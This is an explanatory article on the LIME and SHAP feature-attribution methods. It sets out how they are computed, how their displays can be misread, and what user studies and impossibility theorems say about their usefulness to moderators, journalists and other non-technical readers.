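# LIME and SHAP explanations for non-technical users: what they compute, who can read them, and whether they help decisions

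## What feature attribution is and who reads it

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its part in that output. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. Machine-learning researchers built both, and machine-learning engineers have been their main users. But researchers and companies have also proposed them for content moderators, journalists, doctors and people affected by automated decisions. Few of these readers have trained a model, and it is not obvious that the numbers help them.

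A moderator reviewing social media posts might see one labelled "age-based cyberbullying", with a confidence score of 0.94 and a few of its words in red, and have to confirm or dismiss the flag. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of such a screen, which uses SHAP to choose the red words. Its classifier sorts posts into ten categories, including four kinds of cyberbullying and several mental health conditions. The best version labelled 92 per cent of test posts correctly, so about one in twelve got the wrong label. The red words are meant to help the moderator catch these errors.

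The classifier is a model, which is a function that a computer has fitted to many labelled examples to turn an input into an output. The separate pieces of the input are its features, such as the words of a post, a patient's age or a loan applicant's income. The output is the prediction, here one of the ten categories, and the confidence score shows how strongly the model favours it. Attributions are a further set of numbers, one per feature. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) write the general form as a function g(f, x), which takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers. A large positive number on a word means that the word pushed the prediction towards the label, and a negative number means that it pushed the prediction away. LIME gets its numbers by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies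 of the post. SHAP gets them by dividing the difference between this prediction and an average one among the words.

Users usually see an attribution display, such as coloured words or a bar chart, rather than the raw numbers. The prototype in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) pairs LIME with a classifier of toxic comments. It highlights the ten most important words in a comment, coloured by class, and lets the user add words or change their weights.

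Suppose one of the moderator's red words is "school". In Ajayi and colleagues' data, "school" is the word most characteristic of age-based bullying. The highlighting may therefore accurately reflect what the model has learned, which is that posts in this category tend to mention school. That doesn't mean that mentioning school is bullying, or that this post breaks the platform's rules. According to Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, one of the main risks of misreading is that people take a correlation in the training data for a cause in the world.

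LIME and SHAP produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one in experiments on New York apartment prices. It was a linear formula with visible weights for the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Anyone who can multiply can check such a formula, which is the model itself. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model does. How closely it matches is called faithfulness, and users have no way to verify it, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Different post-hoc methods can also produce conflicting explanations.

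A simple model can be much less accurate than a complex one on text. When Ajayi and colleagues tried a simple model that assigns weights to words and word pairs, its accuracy was 82 per cent, ten points below their best neural network. With 5,000 words and pairs to look through, it is also hard to read. Siwek and colleagues still suggest that readable models may be the more reliable choice where the stakes are high.

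Attributions for a single post are also local explanations, meaning they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall, for instance which words most often lead it to flag harmless posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP in this way to audit commercial moderation systems, which took more than a million queries. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that global explanations suit someone looking for bias or scientific understanding, and local ones suit someone who needs a justification for a specific decision. The moderator reviewing one post needs a local explanation, but cannot conclude from it that "school" will count for as much in the next post.

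### Who the readers are

Developers were the first readers of feature attributions and are the largest group. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people, some thirty of them about explanations already in use, and found that the most common audience was machine-learning engineers, who used explanations mainly for debugging. One company had trained a detector of raised cheeks on the same videos as its smile detector, and heatmaps showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so this shortcut had worked on the training data. A developer who sees the problem can respond to it, for example by rebuilding the model in simpler parts.

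A moderator applies a written policy to one post, usually quickly, and cannot retrain the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim group spotting inappropriate language on social media with preventing medical errors at the bedside because both require a quick decision about a particular case. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had a tool for moderators that could highlight the word that counted most when the model flagged a malicious review.

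Journalists and fact-checkers need to know whether a claim is true. If a classifier labels an article as fake and the display highlights "shocking" in the headline, the highlight may explain the label, but it isn't evidence about whether the event took place. Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason in *Verifiable by construction* that these readers need evidence they can verify, and that weights on single words lack the context to provide it.

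People affected by a model's decision need a way to seek recourse or contest it, according to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). Attributions serve that need badly. For example, a firm in the study by Bhatt and colleagues converts SHAP-style numbers into statements for lenders such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not see these percentages, and they could not have changed their age if they had. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would change the prediction, at least gives an applicant something to act on. It might state that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income were $5,000 higher. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that research on explanations has yet to explore the needs of affected people in any depth.

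All of these readers except the developer may be non-technical, meaning that they have no training in machine learning, though they may know a great deal about other things. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to labels like "layperson" and "end user" because they overlook this other knowledge. A doctor and a patient, for example, can both be end users of the same diagnostic tool. They propose asking separately what a person knows about machine learning, the subject matter and the wider social setting from formal study, from using tools and from lived experience. A veteran moderator might have no formal knowledge of machine learning but recognise a slur that the classifier's developers have never heard. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) adds that experts in a subject want explanations in its terms, while affected people may know neither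 the subject nor the technology.

Problems tend to arise when one group hands its work to another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The clinicians or road-safety managers who receive the list want to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data. But job titles don't always show what people need from an explanation. Suresh and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants the same feature-by-feature detail as a developer but lacks the developer's training.

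### What it means for an explanation to help

The claim that the red words help moderators could mean three things. First, it could mean that moderators who see the words know better what the classifier does. This is tested comprehension, which researchers measure most often by forward simulation, where a person looks at an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Second, it could mean that moderators like the display, trust the system more or feel that they understand it, which is called perceived understanding. Researchers measure this kind of satisfaction or trust by asking moderators about it. Third, it could mean that moderators make more correct decisions about posts. Decision quality includes noticing when the classifier is wrong, and moderators who fail to notice and accept its wrong output are showing overreliance.

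*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) sets out the hypothesis that satisfying explanations give users a good mental model of the system, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. If that were right, researchers could evaluate explanations with a user satisfaction questionnaire alone.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested the first link by asking 189 people to choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security benefits in made-up cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the right answers, another received empty ones with no new information, and a third received none. All three then took a test without help. People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had read empty ones, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. The useful-explanation group did not make clearly smaller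 errors than the group with no explanations, though it did earn clearly higher bonus payments for accuracy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports better performance from useful explanations and no difference in the survey ratings.

People can also understand a model better without making better decisions with it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which had 3,800 participants in all, some people saw the formula behind the model's price estimates and others saw only the estimates. Those who saw a formula with just two features were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely, although doing so would have made their own guesses more accurate. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers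 suspected information overload, and the difference nearly disappeared when they added a note pointing out the odd layout.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people preferred one kind of explanation but made better decisions with another. Participants judged whether the fat content of plates of food was above a given level, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice by either listing the main ingredients or showing four similar plates. Of the participants, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 per cent trusted it more. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists and 63 per cent of the time with the similar plates.

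None of these experiments used LIME or SHAP. They show that the three outcomes can diverge, so one cannot be inferred from another, but they don't show how often this happens with attributions. Satisfaction is also hard to interpret on its own. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten machine-learning novices and ten experts a tool with SHAP and two global methods. The novices tended to rate the explanations higher, while the experts complained of missing detail. With only twenty participants, the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, the ratings don't show whether the novices were satisfied because the tool met their needs or because they could not tell what it left out.

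### Three levels of evaluation

What a study can show also depends on who takes part and what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, and the standard advice that the evaluation should match the claim is also theirs.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. To evaluate the moderator's red words this way, a researcher could delete them from the post and run the classifier again. If the confidence score drops sharply, the words probably did matter to the model. Such tests are cheap and can compare the faithfulness of methods across thousands of posts, but they don't measure how readers interpret the result. Baer and colleagues tested how much faithfulness affects comprehension. They showed 200 people curves with highlighted stretches, in the style of an attribution display, and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The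 highlights overlapped with the stretch that determined the answer by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Accuracy was lower at 70 per cent than at 100 but fell no further at 55, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. A small improvement on a faithfulness metric may therefore not help readers understand the model.

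In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. For example, volunteers with no experience of moderation might look at posts with words marked in red and guess which posts the classifier flagged. This is the natural way to measure comprehension, and it lets researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the time allowed, but it is a weaker guide to decisions. Buçinca and colleagues also ran their food study in this form, asking a separate group to predict the AI's answers. This time both kinds of explanation yielded 64 per cent accuracy, and the preference reversed, with 62 per cent choosing the AI that showed similar plates. The researchers' explanation is that people who must predict the AI have to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. A moderator with a full queue is surely making their own decisions.

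In an application-grounded study, the intended users do their real task. Working moderators would judge posts from their own queue under their own policy, some with the red words and some without, and the researcher would count correct decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with human-written explanations. Only this level tests directly whether the display helps its intended users do their task. Such studies are slow and expensive, and a result for one platform's moderators need not hold for another's, let alone for journalists. As a compromise, *Position* (2026) proposes keeping the automated metrics but first checking, for each task, that a better score goes with better human performance.

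Few researchers have done studies with people of either kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had carried it out. The search would miss any paper that tested people without mentioning it there, so the true share is probably higher. In an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, it was one in five. But Suh and colleagues note that their figure would rise only to 7 per cent even if they had undercounted tenfold. Many of the 128 papers relied on college students, some on two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

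## What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by running the model again on altered versions of the input and comparing the scores. With text, altering the input usually means deleting words. If the score falls when a word is deleted, the word was pushing the score up. A word's effect often depends on the words around it, but both methods summarize its effects as a single number, called an attribution. They calculate that number differently, so they can disagree about which word mattered most.

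Suppose a toxicity classifier scores comments from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and someone writes "sick performance" under a concert video. The classifier scores the comment 0.20. It scores "sick" alone 0.70, "performance" alone 0.10 and an empty comment 0.10. It has learned that "sick" is often an insult but is usually praise before "performance".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, showed that SHAP, LIME and several older methods all produce explanations of the same form:

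g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ

Here n is the number of features. Each z′ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, each φ (the Greek letter phi) is one feature's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. Because the formula is a plain sum, a word adds the same amount whatever the other words are. But in the toxicity classifier, adding "sick" to an empty comment raises the score by 0.60, while adding it to "performance" raises the score by only 0.10. No single number matches both increases, so any attribution for "sick" must be a compromise.

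### LIME fits a simple formula near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For text, LIME bases its explanation only on the words, each of which it can keep or remove, although the classifier itself may work with long lists of numbers that nobody could interpret. For an image, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of words, and removes a patch by greying it out.

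LIME then makes many altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep and which ones, and deletes the rest. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a software wrapper around the original LIME code, makes 5,000 copies by default. LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the scores. It also weights each copy by how closely it resembles the original, so a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing ten. Finally, it fits a formula like the one above to the weighted scores, using only a few of the words. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

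Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In this expression f is the classifier, x is the input, and G is a set of formulas simple enough to show to a reader. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the formula g that makes the quantity in brackets as small as possible. L measures how badly g matches the classifier near x. It is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

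L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is its list of switches. The weight of a copy is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω, penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if the formula uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. To stay within this limit, LIME first selects K words with lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

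K therefore determines how much of the explanation a reader sees. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as each user can handle, but they used a fixed value and left testing others to later research.

The online textbook chapter *LIME* uses a real YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", as an example. A classifier gives the comment a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the altered copies that the chapter lists, the probability stays at 0.99 when they contain "channel!" and drops to 0.17 when they don't. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large coefficient and "visit" a coefficient of zero.

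The prediction for that comment depends on one word, and LIME handles such cases well. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, and shows that they are meaningful for linear classifiers and simple decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words LIME should identify. It recovered more than 90 per cent of them.

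"Sick performance" is harder because the two words interact. The comment has only four possible versions, so LIME can use each one once. Suppose the full comment has a weight of 1, each version with one word missing has 0.5, and the empty comment has 0.25. With no limit on the number of words in the formula, the best-fitting formula starts at 0.32, adds 0.27 if "sick" is present and subtracts 0.33 if "performance" is present.

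| Version of the comment | Classifier's score | Weight in LIME | Score from LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sick performance" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 |
| "sick" | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| "performance" | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In this explanation, "performance" is more important than "sick", and it lowers the score. With a limit of one word, LIME would leave out "sick".

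The fit is rough. LIME's formula gives the empty comment a score of 0.32, more than three times the classifier's, and gives "performance" alone a score below zero, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They say the altered copies can also be used to estimate how good the fit is, and that a display could include this estimate. Without it, a reader who sees +0.27 and −0.33 cannot tell whether the fit is good.

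The result also depends on the weights. Suppose each missing word multiplies a version's weight by a factor r, which was 0.5 above. The coefficient of "sick" is then 0.10 + 0.50r/(1 + r), and the coefficient of "performance" is −0.50 + 0.50r/(1 + r). If all versions have equal weight (r = 1), the coefficients are +0.35 and −0.25, and "sick" is the top word. If the altered versions have almost no weight relative to the full comment (r close to 0), the coefficients are about +0.10 and −0.50, and "performance" is the top word. The top word changes from "performance" to "sick" as r rises past 2/3.

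Neither the comment nor the classifier determines which r is right. The textbook chapter calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME, at least for data in tables, and recommends trying several kernel widths to see whether the explanations make sense. The documentation of eli5, a library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

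### SHAP averages over every order

SHAP uses a method from game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among members who contributed different amounts. If the members join one at a time, each member's credit is the change in the winnings when they join. A member's share, now called the Shapley value, is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features are the team members and the model's output is the winnings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, but it became widespread only after Lundberg and Lee published their paper and software.

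SHAP adds the two words to an empty comment in both possible orders. If "sick" comes first, adding it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, a change of +0.60. Adding "performance" then lowers the score to 0.20, a change of −0.50. If "performance" comes first, the score stays at 0.10, and adding "sick" then raises it to 0.20, a change of +0.10. The average change is +0.35 for "sick" and −0.25 for "performance". These add up to +0.10, the difference between the full comment's score of 0.20 and the empty comment's 0.10. SHAP therefore ranks "sick" first, whereas LIME ranked "performance" first.

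The general formula does the same for any number of features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in score when feature i is added to S. |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, which is always one half when there are two words.

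Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the starting value to add up to the model's output. LIME's formula fails this in the example, giving 0.26 for a comment that scores 0.20. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Building on earlier results in game theory, Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with all three properties.

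Some popular methods lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The other gives the same scores, plus 10 for any patient with a cough. An older method, Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in the average score at its question. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas credits the cough with 40 points in the original tree but only 25 in the modified tree, where a cough matters more, because the question about cough comes first there. SHAP averages over both orders of the questions and credits the cough with 30 points in the original tree and 35 in the modified one.

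Because SHAP averages, it hides interactions between words. In "sick performance", the word "sick" adds 0.60 on its own, "performance" adds nothing on its own, and the combination takes away 0.50. SHAP splits the −0.50 equally between the two words, so "performance" gets −0.25 even though it has no effect by itself. Lundberg and colleagues propose reporting the parts separately as SHAP interaction values, here +0.60 for "sick", 0 for "performance" and −0.50 for the pair. These values are much closer to what the classifier has learned, but a comment of twenty words has 190 pairs, far too many to show a moderator.

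### What counts as absent

Most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so any method that compares a feature's presence with its absence needs some way to simulate absence. This is easy for a word like "sick", which can be deleted from a comment, but harder for a patient's age, because every patient has one. The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only after a way to simulate absence has been chosen, and it doesn't determine which one to choose.

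Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, which in practice is the average prediction over inputs that share those feature values. When no features are known, v(S) is the average prediction over all inputs. All of SHAP's attributions start from this baseline, which the software calls the base value.

The baseline can make the sign of an attribution surprising. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average value. Suppose such a model adds $50,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom, and the average apartment has two. An apartment with one bathroom gets an attribution of −$50,000 for bathrooms because it has one fewer than average, even though its bathroom raises the predicted price. If the average apartment had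 only one, the attribution would be zero.

Whoever sets up the explanation chooses the background data, which are the inputs that define this average. For tree models, the SHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 random examples. The R package kernelshap draws 200 if the user doesn't supply any, and also accepts a single "off" input, such as a blank image. A loan applicant's income might count in their favour if the background contains all applicants, but against them if it contains only approved ones.

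Averaging over inputs that share the known features is also difficult, because there may be few of them. A common shortcut is to fill the gaps with values from random background examples, as if the features were independent. This can create inputs that don't exist, such as a six-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. A cruder shortcut fills each gap with the feature's average value. For tree models, the SHAP library lets users choose between random background examples and a method that relies on counts from the model's training. By default, it uses background examples if it has them and the training counts otherwise. Two hospitals could therefore get different attributions from the same model for the same patient, because of a setting that no clinician sees.

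To alter a text, LIME deletes words, while the text tool described in SHAP's *API Reference* masks tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With both methods, many of the altered versions are fragments that nobody would post, and the attributions depend partly on how the classifier scores them.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

A twenty-word comment has more than a million possible versions, and each additional word doubles that number. Computing SHAP values directly from the formula is therefore feasible only for very short inputs.

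KernelSHAP, which works with any model, gets around this by turning SHAP into a version of LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives each altered version the weight

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Versions with nearly all or nearly none of the words get the largest weights. In a comment of ten words, a version with one word counts 70 times as much as a version with five. The full and empty comments have infinite weight, which forces the fitted formula to match the classifier exactly on both.

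In the toxicity example, the formula must therefore start at 0.10 and end at 0.20. The two one-word versions have equal weight, and the best fit is +0.35 for "sick" and −0.25 for "performance", as before. LIME and KernelSHAP can fit the same kind of formula to the same four scores and differ only in the weights. For longer texts, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the versions, so its values are estimates.

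As Lundberg and Lee point out, LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and the resulting attributions can violate local accuracy or consistency. The weights are meant to favour comments close to the one being explained, using a kernel width that someone has to pick. KernelSHAP gives an almost empty comment as much weight as an almost complete one, which is odd if the aim is to describe how the classifier treats comments close to the original.

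TreeSHAP is a much faster method for models that combine many decision trees, which are common for tabular data such as medical or loan records. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the method follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. Repeating this for every set of features would take too long, so TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks the share of all sets that would reach each end point. Computing time therefore grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The result is exact, but only for the chosen way of simulating absent features.

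Speed matters in content moderation. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took around ten minutes for a large image classifier. TreeSHAP cannot explain the neural networks that now classify most text. The SHAP library may save time on those networks by treating a whole phrase or sentence as a single feature.

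### Displays and their units

The simplest display is a bar chart with one bar per feature. Each bar's length shows the size of the attribution, and its direction shows the sign. Ribeiro and colleagues put such a chart next to the text and highlighted the words from the chart in the text.

A waterfall plot also shows how the attributions add up. It starts at the bottom with the average output, and each row moves the total up (red) or down (blue) until it reaches the prediction, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page. Features appear in order of attribution size, with the largest at the top. By default the plot has at most ten rows and merges the smallest attributions into one. For "sick performance", the plot would start at 0.10, go down by 0.25 to −0.15 for "performance" and then up by 0.35 to 0.20 for "sick". No comment can have a toxicity score of −0.15, so a reader who takes the rows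 for steps in the classifier's reasoning, rather than pieces of a sum, will be puzzled.

A force plot lays the same pieces end to end along a horizontal line, with red ones raising the output and blue ones lowering it. To save space, the SHAP library labels only features that account for more than 5 per cent of the total size of the attributions.

Coloured text is probably the easiest display for someone who doesn't read charts, but it is also the least precise. The SHAP library's version hides the numbers until the user clicks on a word. The example on SHAP's *text plot* page is a favourable review of a Mel Brooks comedy. "But" has the largest attribution, +2.49, ahead of "lovable" with +2.39 and "impressive" with +2.22. This makes some sense in context, because "But" comes right after the complaint "Many of the jokes fall flat" and introduces the praise. A reader who sees only a bright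 red "But" has to work this out. The complaint gets a single attribution of −0.78, so the display cannot show which of its words mattered.

Colours also mean different things in different tools. In SHAP's plots, red marks whatever raises the output, so it marks praise in the film review and would mark suspected abuse in a toxicity display. The LIME paper has an example of a patient with suspected flu, in which green marks symptoms that support the diagnosis and red marks evidence against it. A doctor who moved from one display to the other could take red to mean the opposite of what it does.

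The numbers in the film review are log-odds, not probabilities. A probability p is converted to log-odds by ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and lower probabilities become negative. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The review's base value of −2.17 corresponds to a 10 per cent probability of being positive, and its final score of 3.63 corresponds to 97 per cent.

In log-odds, the attributions for "sick performance" are +1.93 and −1.12. Such numbers have no fixed equivalent in percentage points, because their effect depends on the starting probability. Adding 1.93 raises a probability of 10 per cent to 43 per cent, but one of 90 per cent only to 98 per cent.

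The scale a reader sees may depend on the software used to build the model. By default, SHAP uses log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost and probabilities for random forests built with scikit-learn, two machine-learning libraries. The force plot can label its axis in probabilities, but the arrows keep their lengths in log-odds, so two arrows of equal length can stand for very different changes in probability. LIME's coefficients cannot always be read as changes in probability either. The word "channel!" in the YouTube comment had a coefficient of 6.18, and a probability cannot change by more than 1.

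### The natural misreading

Deleting "sick" lowers the comment's score by only 0.10, from 0.20 to the 0.10 that "performance" scores alone. A moderator who sees +0.35 on "sick" will naturally assume that deleting it would lower the score by 0.35, to −0.15.

| Word | SHAP value | LIME coefficient | What deleting the word does to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sick" | +0.35 | +0.27 | lowers it by 0.10 |
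| "performance" | −0.25 | −0.33 | raises it by 0.50 |

The error for "performance" could affect a decision. Suppose the platform flags every comment with a score above 0.50. A reader going by the SHAP value would expect the comment to score 0.45 without "performance" and to stay up. It would actually score 0.70, and the platform would flag it.

The SHAP value is correct, but it averages many comparisons, and deleting the word from the full comment is only one of them. In a twenty-word comment, that comparison has a weight of one twentieth. The rest use shorter versions of the comment, which the moderator never sees. If words didn't interact, every comparison would give the same result, so the SHAP value, the LIME coefficient and the effect of deletion would all agree, and the misreading would do no harm. But words often interact, as in negation and sarcasm. Someone who wants to know what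 would happen without a word can get the answer directly from a counterfactual explanation, such as "without 'performance', this comment would score 0.70".

With tabular data, readers can make a similar mistake about changing a value. The SHAP library demonstrates its waterfall plot with a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply reduces the predicted chance. The documentation warns that the plot cannot show the effect of changing the gain, so readers cannot infer from it that capital gains generally count against people in this model or that larger gains would count more. A separate plot of many people shows that small gains are a worse sign than no gain, but the documentation does not explain why.

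### User tests in the original papers

Both methods came with experiments on people, most of whom were not specialists. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three. They used online posts about Christianity and atheism in which a classifier can score well for bad reasons. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. One classifier trained on these posts was 94 per cent accurate on similar posts but only 57 per cent accurate on websites about religion. Another, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, was 89 per cent accurate on the posts and 69 per cent accurate on the websites.

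In the first experiment, online workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation had six words, and each worker saw six posts. Most workers chose correctly, and they did best when LIME generated the explanations and a procedure picked a varied set of posts. A simpler explanation method, which removes the most influential words one after another, also worked well. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone.

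In the second experiment, workers looked at LIME explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and gave the new versions to more workers, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on the religious websites improved, and each version took less than eleven minutes of work. This is good evidence that people without training in machine learning can spot irrelevant words, although cleaning up a classifier is a task for developers rather than moderators.

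The best-known of the three experiments involved 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students first saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. After the students saw the parts of each photo that LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No separate group looked at the photos a second time without LIME's highlights, but the change is large. The experiment shows that LIME can expose a glaring flaw to people who already know what a misleading correlation is.

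Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They told 30 online workers about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked how much each symptom contributed to a score of 2. As with "sick performance", the two features together score lower than one alone. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point. Another 52 workers divided $5 among three men whose winnings depended on the best individual result in a quiz. The men had answered five, four and no questions correctly, and SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In both tests, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. Lundberg and colleagues later showed 34 workers the decision tree for fever and cough and asked them to divide the 60 points by which having both symptoms raised a patient's risk. The most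 common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's.

These results support the claim that Shapley's rule matches many people's sense of fairness, at least in small problems. They provide little evidence about whether people can read a SHAP display, because the workers already knew exactly how the score came about and produced the attributions themselves. A moderator has to use attributions to understand a classifier whose workings are unknown.

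## What the mathematics says the scores cannot tell a reader

Some questions about attributions can be answered without user studies. If two models behave differently but get the same attributions, no reader, however skilled, can use the attributions to tell them apart. Researchers have constructed many such pairs. Most of these results concern exact SHAP values or a perfect LIME fit, so better software or reader training would not remove the problem.

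### Would the result change if this were different?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive SHAP value for a loan applicant's income doesn't imply that a higher income would help. An applicant who sees a positive bar next to "income" will probably conclude that it would.

Consider a model that uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns $40,000 an approval score of 0.60, and the average score over all applicants is 0.50. Because income is the only feature, SHAP assigns it the whole difference, +0.10. The calculation uses nothing else about the model. Two models could both produce these numbers, yet one might give 0.65 to someone earning $42,000 while the other gives 0.55. Their averages can still match if the models also differ on applicants with much higher or lower incomes. A $2,000 raise would increase the applicant's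 approval score under the first model and reduce it under the second, but the SHAP value for income is +0.10 in both cases.

The theorem extends this argument to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. LIME lacks completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

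The result also assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the reader is asking about (incomes between $38,000 and $42,000, for example). The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that a model can behave in any chosen way inside the range and still have any chosen attribution, because its behaviour outside the range can offset the effect of its behaviour inside.

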